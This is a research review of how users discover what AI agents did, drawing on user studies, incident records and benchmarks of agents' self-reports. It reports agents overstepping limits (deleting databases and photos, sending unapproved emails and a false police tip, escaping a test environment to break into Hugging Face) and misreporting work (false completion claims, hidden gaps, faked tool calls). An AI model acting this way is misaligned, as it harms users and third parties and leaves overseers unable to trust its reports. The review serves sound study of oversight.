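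Pochampally and colleagues suggest that students withdrew trust because the email was irreversible and visible to someone else, rather than because of the stakes. Their main evidence is the comparison with the submission check. Students could lose marks by handing in the wrong file, yet they trusted the agent more on that task and had much less desire for it to ask first. The explanation is plausible, since a student can ignore a bad recommendation but can't take back an email that a professor has read.

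But five tasks can't settle the question. In the submission check, the agent only recommended a file and the student made the final decision, so the agent didn't take the high-stakes step itself. The email was the only task in which the agent's action reached another person, so it differed from the submission check in reversibility, visibility and whether the agent acted or advised. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these causes. They conclude that high stakes alone aren't enough to produce the reaction, but that is doubtful if the agent's own action had low stakes. All the students also did the tasks in the same order, with a single agent that sent email without a preview.

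A better test would vary stakes, reversibility and visibility independently, ideally using versions of the same task. Two levels of each would give eight combinations. In one version, the student might have ten minutes to unsend the email.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) uses pairs of written scenarios designed to differ in one feature. The benchmark mainly tests AI models, but three computer science students also judged whether the agent should act or check first. The share of scenarios in which most of the students would let the agent act fell by 10 percentage points when the stakes were higher, and by the same amount when the action was irreversible. It did not change when the action was visible to others.

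This evidence is too thin to overturn the earlier claim, which it seems to contradict. Stakes and reversibility had only ten usable pairs each, so a 10-point drop represents one pair. The scenarios also left little room for some effects to appear. In 90% of the low-stakes versions, most of the students would already have stopped the agent. In every visibility scenario, most would have let it act, whether or not other people would see the result.

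The same judgments suggest that people don't always hold an agent to the wording of a request. In 12 pairs of cases, the agent's action was the same, but the user asked for it in one case and for something narrower in the other. In one of the narrower cases, the user asks only to hear about conflicts in her calendar, and the agent moves a meeting. Votes for letting the agent act fell from 81% when the user had asked for the action to 53% when the user hadn't, but the majority still favoured acting in eight of the 12 narrower cases. The judgments came from three students looking at fictional calendars, so they are weak evidence about users in general. They do fit Yan's experiment, in which people approved many actions that went beyond the task.

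Expectations also change with experience. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people were significantly less willing to grant an agent permissions after it made a mistake. Users can only respond this way to mistakes they notice.

### Which failures users notice and remember

Mittal and colleagues tried to find out which failures users encounter and which they expect to notice. Their Reddit study began with 163,487 posts from eight forums, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model identified a delegation failure in 4,367 of them. The resulting taxonomy, MANDATE, has 23 kinds of failure in seven groups.

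The most common complaint, at 15% of the descriptions, was that an agent kept running without making progress. Complaints that an agent broke explicit instructions made up 13%, and complaints that it departed from the expected course, such as an agreed plan, made up 12%. Complaints about agents taking consequential actions without asking outnumbered complaints about unnecessary questions by 276 to 81. People are more likely to post about a deleted folder than about an extra prompt, so these counts don't show that agents ask too rarely.

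In a validation test, the language model missed about a third of the failures that human readers found. A more basic problem is that the posts, like the incidents Wang and colleagues collected, leave out failures nobody discovered.

Mittal and colleagues therefore didn't use the posts to estimate how common each failure was. In July and August 2026, they surveyed 73 people who often delegate tasks to agents. Each first described from memory a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 gave a specific example of a delegation failure, and the answers covered 14 of the 23 kinds. Each participant then read short scenarios about five kinds of failure and said whether they had experienced them. With these reminders, participants together reported experiencing all 23 kinds.

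How often people recalled a failure unaided had almost no correlation with how many had experienced it (Spearman's rho was −0.06, on a scale from −1 to 1 where zero means no relationship). For example, 13 of 16 people had experienced excessive flattery or apology from an agent, but nobody had mentioned it at the start. The ranking of complaints on Reddit was also almost unrelated to how many people had experienced each failure, with a correlation of 0.03.

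This is a good reason not to rely on a question like "What has gone wrong with your agent?" It is weaker evidence about memory, because participants had to describe only one incident and may have chosen the most dramatic. The ranking of recalled failures is also very rough, since it is based on 36 usable answers spread over 23 kinds of failure.

Participants rated how serious each kind of failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They generally rated the more serious kinds as harder to notice (rho = −0.61). Those rated both serious and hard to notice included bypassing security controls, taking consequential actions without asking, and falsely reporting which actions the agent took. If these ratings are accurate, users are less likely to notice the more serious failures.

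However, the ratings record what people think they would notice, and nobody tested whether they actually would. People may also rate a failure as severe because it is hidden, in which case part of the correlation comes from one rating influencing the other.

People who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe and easier to notice than did people who only thought it plausible. Failures that few participants had experienced would therefore tend to be rated as more severe and harder to notice. However, people can only report failures they noticed. Five of 17 people said an agent had bypassed a security control, and anyone whose agent had done so without their knowledge would have answered no.

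The samples are also small, with 14 to 17 people rating each kind of failure. One of 14 reported an agent exposing private information, which is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to about a third. Most participants worked in software or research, so the rates might be quite different among people who use an agent to book holidays.

The survey also asked what people would do after each failure. Among those who had experienced the failure, the most common long-term response was to change the agent's instructions (36% of remedies). After false reports, people tended to check the work themselves. One participant now reviews every change before saving it instead of trusting the agent's summary. People who were only imagining a failure were more likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions.

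Experienced users' preference for instructions is a little worrying, since agents breaking explicit instructions was the second most common complaint on Reddit. In their code study, Feng and colleagues found that the program enforced some limits, while others were only requests in the text given to the model. An agent told not to send messages at night and one that can't send them may behave identically for weeks. A user can't tell from the conversation which kind of limit she has.

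### How practitioners oversee agents

The October 2026 study *Let the Agent Do It?* gives a fuller account of how people who use agents at work try to stay informed. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners, then surveyed 115 others about the patterns found in the interviews.

When asked how they oversee agents, 69% of respondents said they intervene while the agent works, 52% check the result at the end, 51% set limits in advance, and 40% sometimes let the agent run with little monitoring. Respondents could choose several answers, and many adjust their oversight to the task. For instance, 70% pay more attention when the work is important or risky, and 32% relax once an agent has proved reliable. Deadlines also affect oversight. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver something said they decided not to read any of the agent's code and shipped it because it worked when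 tested.

Most respondents (63%) considered agents partly or conditionally transparent, while 27% considered them transparent and 8% did not. Even so, 73% said they fully understood what agents do. But 63% doubted that agents were doing what they claimed to do, so at least 36% reported both full understanding and doubt. They may have meant that they understand how agents work in general but can't be sure what one did on a particular occasion. Almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at greater length, described their understanding as partial or absent.

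Answers about attention also depended on the question. About 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read permission requests carefully. The survey skipped these questions for the eight people who said they hadn't noticed agents asking for permission, so the results probably overstate how attentive the group is.

When asked what they would change, 58% of respondents wanted a lasting record such as an audit log, 56% wanted finer control over what agents can do or reach, and 46% wanted to see what an agent had accessed. One interviewee imagined a map of the computer's files showing where the agent had been. But 42% admitted to sometimes skimming or skipping the agent's displayed reasoning, so wanting a log is poor evidence that someone will read it. One respondent wanted to avoid constantly watching agents by confining them to chosen folders, a limit that works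 without monitoring.

Practitioners may also be less willing than consumers to share personal information with an agent. In the survey, 59% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, though email is central to what Meta and OpenAI advertise for Muse and Dots. People can also abandon the limits they state, as happened in Yan's experiment.

### Choosing not to look

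Some users don't want to see everything their agent does. In the second part of their November 2026 study, Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women who had built or modified AI companions. Nine of the women described their companion as a romantic partner. The companions ran on general-purpose models, with additions such as long-term memory, scheduled activity and tools.

One woman worked hard to connect an email tool so that her AI companion could write to pen pals directly. Forwarding the messages herself would have been easier, but she wanted it to have correspondence she wouldn't need to read, as part of "his own life". Another said she rarely interfered with what her companion wrote in its diaries and letters. Feng and colleagues interpret both cases as users limiting their own oversight out of respect.

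The evidence that they left these texts unread is weak. The interviews didn't establish whether the first woman later read any of the letters, and someone can read a diary without interfering with it. But privacy is a different motive from approval fatigue or lack of time, and a shorter log or a clearer prompt wouldn't persuade someone to read letters she regards as private.

Even these users had limits. When the second woman's companion revealed her occupation in a forum post, she had it delete and revise the post. Feng and colleagues propose a principle they call "protective visibility", under which users needn't review what an agent writes for itself. However, two kinds of material should always remain open to inspection and correction:

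- records about the user, including the agent's inferences, any revisions, and what a request to forget actually removes
- actions with consequences outside the relationship, such as public posts, purchases and messages to other people

The pen-pal letters belong in the second group because real people receive them. The woman could leave them unread, but the system would have to keep them available to her.

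This division would also suit ordinary agents. In the house move, the user can ignore the agent's notes comparing removal firms, but she should be able to see the quote it accepted and the contract it cancelled. The software also doesn't have to predict which facts matter to her.

Sorting the material would be harder, because a companion's diary about its afternoon might include a guess about why the user hasn't written, and so also be a record about her. In one system whose code Feng and colleagues examined, the companion's record of the relationship came to include the user's responses to earlier messages, and the researchers found no code that would show her that record.

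Feng and colleagues haven't tested the principle with users, and ten women recruited through one social media platform can't show how many people would want it. The principle also guarantees only that users can look. If a letter to a pen pal revealed the woman's home address, she would have no reason to open it unless something alerted her.

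## Case reports of messages, purchases and deletions users learned of afterwards

Surveys mostly record the failures that users remember or can imagine. Incident reports describe specific cases in which an agent did something unwanted, and the better ones also explain how somebody found out. They are therefore useful for learning how users discover an agent's actions, but they provide very little evidence of how often agents do unwanted things.

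### The 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues began with 3,754 records from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, as of 17 June 2026. They looked for records that involved any of 98 agent products, carried an "agentic" tag, or had "agent" or "bot" in the title. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They read the news reports behind each one and dropped 255, mostly because the system wasn't an agent or the harm didn't arise between the agent and the people dealing with it.

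Two of the researchers developed the categories by writing a short description of what went wrong in each of 200 cases, grouping similar descriptions, and revising the groups over more than sixteen rounds until they had 12 kinds of failure. They then coded 139 incidents separately. Their agreement on the 12 categories ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

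The researchers classed 38 incidents as "limited visibility", in which users couldn't see what the agent was doing, and 261 as "boundary violation", in which the agent went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. These counts don't show how much more often agents overstep than users lose track of them, because the 38 are only some of the cases in which users lost track. During revisions, the researchers merged cases where users couldn't tell what the agent could access into boundary violation. Another 152 incidents involved errors that nobody noticed before they affected later actions or other people.

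Of the 261 cases, 170 also have little to do with delegated tasks because the user took part in each step. In one, a student asked an image tool for a more professional headshot and it lightened her skin. In the other 91 cases, agents took the lead, which is closer to how people use Muse or Dots.

These counts can't be converted into rates because nobody knows how many tasks the agents carried out without incident. The collections depend on press coverage, which favours severe outcomes, consumer products and stories in English. Of the incidents with "agent" in the title, one collection had 20 and the other had 16, but only six appeared in both. If each collection had captured most publicly reported cases, far more would have appeared in both.

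Wang and colleagues also checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records they had set aside and found 23 that belonged in the study, which implies that they missed roughly 230 in total. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the collection is probably a good guide to the kinds of failure that reach the public, but a better search could considerably change the numbers in each category.

### Messages and posts

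In the oldest of the relevant message cases, Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, recorded a private conversation between a woman in Portland and her husband and sent it to one of the husband's employees. The couple didn't know until the employee told them.

A more recent case drew much more attention, though the evidence for it is much weaker. In September 2026, a Reddit user claimed that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from their Gmail account without permission (Hindustan Times, *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online*, 2026). Another person's X post with screenshots of the discussion got more than 8.2 million views. But IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026) found no independent evidence that the email was sent.

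The only evidence is one person's word and screenshots of what a chatbot wrote. Agents sometimes report actions they didn't take, so even genuine screenshots wouldn't establish that the FBI received anything. A copy in the account's sent folder would be better evidence, and an acknowledgement from the FBI would be better still. The user can't take the email back if ChatGPT did send it, and has a false belief about what happened in their own account if it didn't.

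According to OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), testers of a personal assistant called Instinct complained in August 2026 that it sent emails without their consent and kept accessing their inboxes after they had revoked its access. The entry is AI-generated, so it is better treated as a lead than as an established account. If the entry is right, the continued access is more worrying than the emails, because people who believe they have disconnected an agent have no reason to keep checking on it.

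Unlike private messages, posts that an agent publishes can be found by strangers without any help from the user. An agent built on OpenClaw, whose task was to contribute code, submitted some to a software project. A volunteer maintainer rejected the code because AI had generated it. The agent then searched for information about him and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping.

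Wang and colleagues don't report what the agent's operator knew, or when. The operator may have encouraged the agent to argue back, seen a draft, or found out from other people's reactions. Whoever controls the site can delete such a post, but the people who have read it will still remember the accusation.

An agent can also misstate its principal's rules. Cursor, the coding-tool company, had an AI agent answering support emails under the name "Sam". The agent told customers that a login bug was expected behaviour under a policy limiting them to one device, but Cursor had no such policy. Customers took the message for an official statement, complained in public and, by some reports, cancelled their subscriptions.

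The principal in that case was a company, and its customers had good reason to complain. A consumer might take much longer to learn what an agent has done. If the agent arranging the house move tells the removal firm that the flat will be empty by 9am, the user may find out only when the crew arrives and she is still packing. If the agent accepts terms on the firm's website, she may not find out until the firm relies on them. Whether such acts bind her is a legal question.

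### Purchases and payments

The best-documented purchase is a carton of eggs that OpenAI's Operator bought in 2025, when the journalist Geoffrey Fowler was testing it for the Washington Post. The NZ Herald reprinted his first-hand account. Fowler asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered and gave it his address. He also logged in to grocery delivery services for it, without thinking about the credit cards he had saved there.

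Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved to Instacart instead. He walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

The eggs cost $13.19, more than twice the price on the first site, and delivery, fees and a tip added $18.24. The total of $31.43 matches the figure in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. Operator reported the purchase but gave the total as $19.68, which was $11.75 too low. Fowler thinks this was probably because Instacart's checkout screen obscured some of the fees.

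OpenAI acknowledged that Operator should have asked for confirmation and hadn't. The case has a named witness, an itemised bill and the company's admission, so it doesn't rest on one person's word. It is less clear whether Fowler could have reversed the order. He doesn't describe trying to cancel it, and a photograph in the AI Incident Database copy of his article shows the carton delivered to his door.

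Earlier in the same test, Operator told him it had found an internet plan for $13 a month. He was paying $68, so he looked at the browser window and saw that the plan was $13 cheaper than his current one. He caught that mistake because he was present and the price seemed implausible. With the eggs, he had left the room and didn't expect there to be a price to check.

An attacker gained access to the dashboard of a cryptocurrency trading agent and used deceptive prompts to make it move funds. According to Wang and colleagues, nobody saw the queued instructions until 55.5 ether, worth about $106,200, had left the wallet. A record of completed actions would have shown the transfer accurately, but too late to prevent it. The owner needed to see the instructions early enough to stop the agent from carrying them out.

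In other cases, the problem builds up through small decisions. One of Anthropic's Claude models ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers talked it into cutting prices, giving away stock and buying a live fish, until the business went broke. A single discount would have looked harmless on a receipt, so the owner of a business like this would have had to check the running total to see where it was heading.

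### Deletions

Users may not notice a deletion because the only sign may be the absence of something nobody is looking for. Claude Cowork allegedly deleted family photographs while tidying a desktop, and the user learned of the loss only after the folder was gone. According to the title of the incident record that Wang and colleagues cite, the deletion is alleged and the desktop belonged to the user's wife, so the person who gave the instruction may not have known what was in the folder. Wang and colleagues don't report whether the family recovered the photographs. They note that no attacker or unsafe request was involved. The agent misread an ordinary instruction, and the user had no chance to correct it.

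In the Gmail case, a director of alignment at Meta, whose job concerns making AI systems behave as intended, watched an OpenClaw agent begin deleting her inbox in bulk. She repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but the commands had no effect. By the time she got to her computer and ended the process, the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. A working stop button might have saved them, but better information would not have, because she knew about the deletions from the start.

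Users can also learn of an action only afterwards because the agent acts so quickly. A Cursor coding agent deleted the main database of the company PocketOS, along with every backup stored on the same system, in about nine seconds. It used an access token that someone had issued for managing web domains. The gap in knowledge began well before the deletion, because the token's purpose did not suggest that it also allowed destructive changes to the live system. The company founder whose database Replit's agent deleted also learned of the deletion only once it was complete.

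Whether deleted files can be restored often depends on a technical detail that the user has no reason to know. Google's Antigravity agent set out to clear one project's cache but wiped an entire section of the user's drive. The command it used bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts at recovery largely failed. If it had used the ordinary delete function, the user could probably have restored the files.

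A deletion can also affect someone who has never used the agent. While exploring what it could do in a gym's booking system, one agent removed another member from a waiting list. When asked to undo this, it reported that it couldn't restore the member's place. The agent's user evidently found out, but the other member may have seen only that the class stayed full.

### When developers lose track

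Companies that build agents have missed what their agents did, even though they have staff, logs and monitoring software that ordinary users lack. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions by its models on real websites, during tests and internal use. The best-known incident took place on 18 July. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had been assigned to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a form for sending tips to the police.

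In the form, the model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description of a suspect. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) also reports that Anthropic had banned the model from buying things, opening or signing in to accounts, giving out personal data and making destructive submissions, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms in general.

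Anthropic's staff wrote a sensible list of prohibitions, and the model did something harmful that wasn't on it. Users have the same difficulty when they define the scope of a task. For example, the instruction "don't spend any money" doesn't prohibit an agent from cancelling a user's broadband.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), though Anthropic's own report gives 8 October. Nearly 90% of the delay therefore came before Anthropic knew about the tip. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They had marked the tip as spam and never passed it to investigators, so it probably did little damage, though not because of anything Anthropic did.

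The evidence for this case is strong, since the developer disclosed it against its own interest and the police confirmed receiving the tip. The report also covered other incidents. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) describes one in which a model submitted forms to another government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Bot Mutiny describes another, in which Claude Mythos 5 was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project. The model found a digital key on a state agency's public dashboard and used it to pull data that the agency charges for. This incident is the closest of them to everyday use, because a person wanted data and might have been pleased to get it without asking how.

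Anthropic described the impact of all these cases as minimal and said that, to its knowledge, none involved customer data. It turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works. It has also built tools that blocked all of the reported cases in tests. That is a reasonable start, but the tools' designers knew what those cases looked like, and the tools may not block different ones.

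OpenAI had a more serious lapse in July 2026, when one of its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), a letter from a group of state attorneys general, cites Hugging Face's count of more than 17,000 attacker actions. According to the letter, OpenAI didn't know its agent had escaped, and worked out that the agent was responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. The attorneys general were putting pressure on OpenAI, so this is one side's account of what the company knew.

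### Who noticed first

The people who first noticed these actions were often not the ones who had set the agent to work.

| Action | First to notice | What gave it away | What the account rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording sent by Alexa | The recipient | The recording arrived | Press reports |
| Eggs bought by Operator | The user | An alert from his card app | First-hand account, bill and OpenAI's admission |
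| Photographs deleted | The user | A missing folder | A public incident record that calls it alleged |
| Gmail inbox deleted | The user | She was watching | First-hand account |
| Invented policy at Cursor | Customers | Replies from "Sam" | Press reports and public complaints |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | The victim | Its own detection | Attorneys general, citing the victim's report |
| False police tip | The developer | A discovery 72 days later | Anthropic's report and a police statement |
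| Email to the FBI | The user, if it happened | Apparently the chatbot's own words | One person's word and screenshots |

These few selected cases suggest that how users discover an agent's action depends heavily on what else the action triggers, though they can't establish how discovery usually works. Fowler knew about the eggs within minutes because his card company sends alerts about purchases, whoever makes them. No equivalent service gives people a noticeable alert when an email is sent from their account. They find out if the recipient replies, and the agent may read the reply first. Deleting a file triggers no alert, so its owner may discover the loss only when she next wants the file.

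None of these accounts describes a user who found the unwanted action by opening an activity log. People may seldom open logs, or such cases may seldom be reported. A user who finds a mistaken booking in the log and cancels it has little reason to tell a journalist. The public record therefore probably leaves out cases where checking the log worked, as well as cases where nobody noticed the action.

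A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort the record. Suppose agents make 1,000 unwanted purchases and send 1,000 unwanted messages. Card alerts reveal 90% of the purchases, while replies reveal 10% of the messages. If one in every 100 users who find out makes the incident public, the record will contain nine purchases and one message. A reader would conclude that unwanted purchases are much more common than unwanted messages, when the two were equally common and most of the users whose agents sent messages still didn't know.

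Someone who notices the effect also has to connect it with an agent. The police in Philadelphia saw what looked like a typical anonymous tip from a public form, with no contact details for following it up. If Anthropic hadn't found and disclosed the tip, nobody would have had a reason to count it as an AI incident. The gym member who lost a place on the waiting list was in much the same position as the police. A user whose broadband stops on the 21st, a week before she moves out, will probably assume that the broadband company made a mistake.

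## Tests of whether agents report their own actions accurately

Users usually depend on an agent's own summary to learn what it did, unless something else reveals it, such as a card alert or a puzzled reply. Researchers test these summaries by comparing them with records of the agent's actions or with the files it left behind. Nearly all the tests involve programming. Misleading reports occur often enough in them that an agent saying "done" is weak evidence that the work is finished.

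### How a summary can mislead

The agent handling the house move could mislead its user in several ways. It could say it has cancelled the broadband when it only opened the cancellation page. It could omit an action, for instance by saying "all arranged" without mentioning the broadband. It could describe an action too mildly, for instance by writing "updated your broadband account" after ending the contract. It could rely on weak evidence, for instance by reporting the removal as booked because the firm's website displayed "Thank you for your request".

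Only the false cancellation is clearly execution misrepresentation. A test for false claims could pass both "all arranged" and "updated your broadband account".

The misreports that programmers catch mostly exaggerate what the agent achieved. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied 339 claims from the SWE-chat sessions that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. About 69% of the claims overstated what the work had achieved, while fewer than 4% misstated whether or when an action had happened, or what it had changed.

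The agents had often done real work. One merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place. Another sent a fix to a live service and reported that the service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had examined the previous version. A third tested a plugin in isolation and said that it should start normally, but it froze when the user tried it. Like the public incident reports, these cases include only problems that somebody noticed.

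The Reddit complaints collected by Mittal and colleagues show a wider range of misreports, though not how common they are. Execution misrepresentation made up 10.3% of the complaints. Another 213 were about false statements on the state of the agent's surroundings, and 204 were about false statements on its tools. In one of the complaints about tools, an agent said it couldn't email anyone although it had a Gmail connection. A user who believed this would have no reason to worry about what the agent might send.

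### The Replit database

Replit's agent builds and runs software from instructions in ordinary language. In July 2025 it deleted a company founder's live database during a freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. The agent then reported, in a message quoted by Wang and colleagues, that it had deleted "the entire database without permission".

The founder, Jason Lemkin, wrote at the time that the agent had also told him he couldn't restore the database by rolling it back to an earlier version. He tried anyway and, by his own account, it worked.

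The agent correctly reported the deletion but was wrong about whether the data could be recovered. Had Lemkin believed it, he might have given up on data he could still restore. An agent's actions normally appear in its own record of the session, but whether a database can be restored depends on the service that hosts it, so the agent may have been guessing. It is safer to ask the hosting service, even if the agent has been frank about everything else.

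### What the benchmarks found

To estimate how common misreports are in ordinary programming, Yang and colleagues examined 435 reports, one from each session in a random sample from SWE-chat. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the judgments. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established.

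At least one unfaithful claim appeared in 162 reports, or 37%, and three or more appeared in 57. The published accuracy scores for an automated detector imply that about a fifth of individual claims were unfaithful. The errors varied greatly in importance, but miscounting a list of pending tasks, as one agent did when it reported 14 instead of 10, would count the same as failing to deliver a repair. The second researcher verified existing judgments rather than making new ones, which is a weaker check.

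When users challenged a misreport, correcting it took a median of three more user messages and about six minutes of agent activity, not counting the time users spent reading and thinking between messages.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether agents had opened the files they were asked to review. They gave 12 models five jobs, such as vetting a set of mathematical proofs or deciding whether a payments service was ready for release, and asked each agent to explain how it had scoped its review. A file counted as read if at least one line unique to it had reached the agent. A language model then compared each agent's report with the list of files read and unread.

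In 774 of 1,140 runs (68%), the agent missed at least one file entirely. It falsely claimed a full review in 409 of those, didn't mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in only 152. Results for five of the models show how differently they misled:

| Model | Runs | Missed a file | Claimed a full review | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
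| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 100 | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 40 | 22 | 12 | 6 |

Grok-4.6 usually didn't mention files it hadn't opened, even though it was asked about the scope of its review. A benchmark that counted only false statements would miss these omissions and make Grok-4.6 look like the most honest of the five.

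Agents that left files unread missed more of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in them. Those that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects, and those that admitted a gap missed 77%, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Users of the agents that admitted a gap would at least know that the review was incomplete.

Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates shouldn't be applied to everyday tasks. The one-line standard is generous, however. Among the runs that opened every file, 18% read less than half of the lines. The researchers developed the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. The newest OpenAI and Google models tested were GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results don't cover either company's current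 models.

*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and modify other agents, suggests that claims of completion need more checking than admissions of failure or partial completion. In the building and improvement tasks, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion, though a sample this small is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 13% for such reports.

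In the benchmark's editing tasks, the researchers compared what the modified agents said with logs, output files and the final state of the system. Of 33 runs that delivered a working agent, 13 included at least one contradiction. This check is closer to what a user needs because it covers the result as well as the steps. An agent can complete every action in a log and still leave the files in the wrong state.

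None of these benchmarks measures how often agents leave out actions they took. Yang and colleagues judged the claims in a report, *AgentSWE* counts contradictions, and in the file reviews, the agent failed to mention work it hadn't done. A summary that said only "All arranged" might pass all of them. To test consumer agents for this, researchers could give an agent errands on a test account, list all its purchases, messages and cancellations, and count how many its summary mentions.

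### Developers' own results

Developers also test whether their models report their work honestly, and publish some of the results in system cards, which accompany new models. Anthropic's cards show a large improvement on one test, in which a model summarizes a coding session with failing tests and missing features. According to the blog Digital Applied (2026), which summarized the card for Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator thezvi also concluded from that model's card that honesty had improved, especially in agentic work.

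The 4.6% in Anthropic's test is hard to reconcile with the file reviews, in which the same Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39 of the 53 runs where it had missed a file. The most likely explanation is that the failures in Anthropic's test appear in the material the model has to summarize, while in the file reviews no message shows that a file is unread, so the agent has to compare what it did with what the user asked for. An agent that reliably mentions error messages may therefore still fail to mention steps it skipped.

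Later results from Anthropic are less specific. The executive summary of the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has completed a task, but gives no rate. It also reports that the model more often goes along with system prompts that ask it to assert low-harm falsehoods. System prompts are standing instructions, often written by the business that deploys the model, so users may not know what they contain.

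Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announces the company's best scores so far on an automated audit covering thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic has added longer tasks and impossible ones to its tests, which should give models more chances to claim success falsely. But an overall audit score doesn't show users how often the model's reports are wrong.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the company's card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, Anthropic's analysis linked the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changes behaviour. If it makes models more honest, the scores make them look more honest than they are, and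 the file reviews may also understate the problem.

It is unclear whether agents' reports of their own actions are becoming more accurate. Smyth and colleagues found no sign that more capable models within the Claude or GPT families misled less when they had missed a file. They also cite an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reporting made up about 23% of cases of misaligned behaviour. According to Yang and colleagues, that share has grown over time, but it could have grown because other problems became rarer.

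### Why agents misreport

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training is partly to blame. Developers often give a single score to a model's whole attempt at a task. If the grader sees only a convincing final message, the model can score as well by claiming to have finished as by finishing. It may do both on an easy task, but on a long or tedious one, making the claim takes much less work. Admitting that the work is incomplete may even score lower than falsely claiming to have finished.

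The training tasks may also have been too easy. A model that always did the work it reported would never have been scored on a false report. It could then behave well throughout training and start making false claims on harder tasks. Smyth and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

OpenAI's experience supports the idea that graders are at fault. The company attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 205 of the 219 reviews in which they had missed a file. The training evidently didn't solve the problem of unread files, though it's impossible to say whether it helped without a version that skipped it.

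Agents could also make false reports because they have lost earlier context. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software condenses the earlier parts of a long session. If the condensed version changes "opened the cancellation page" to "cancelled the broadband", the agent will repeat the mistake in its report to the user. This seems especially likely for consumer agents that work for days, but none of these benchmarks isolates the effect. Lost context doesn't explain the file reviews very well, because Smyth and colleagues chose file sets small enough to fit within every model's limit.

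An agent that divides its work among sub-agents relies on their reports much as the user relies on the agent's. As Smyth and colleagues note, Anthropic acknowledged in its card for Opus 5 that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". In the house move, a sub-agent might report that it had compared ten removal firms when it had looked at only three, and the main agent might repeat that claim to the user.

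In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of sub-agents. Agents that had to use them were more likely to open every file, and they made explicit false claims less often overall. But among the reviews that remained incomplete, the share that were misleading rose for the Claude models and stayed at or near 100% for the GPT models. Part of that rise could be a selection effect, since the reviews that remain incomplete even with extra help may be the ones where gaps are hardest to notice. The experiment doesn't show whether the false claims began with the sub-agents.

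An agent may even falsify the record used to check its report. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the outside evaluator METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, according to Smyth and colleagues. Those agents were trying to game a hacking test, so the figure doesn't apply to an email assistant. But most of these benchmarks treat the transcript as the truth, so they would miss a false report that matched a false transcript. It is safest to compare the report with a record that the agent can't alter.

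### What an error rate means for one user

Suppose that 2% of an agent's task reports contain an error that matters to the user. This rate is invented. If she delegates 20 tasks a week, then:

20 × 0.02 = 0.4 wrong reports a week, or one every 2.5 weeks

She has about a one in three chance of getting at least one wrong report in a week, and an 80% chance over four weeks.

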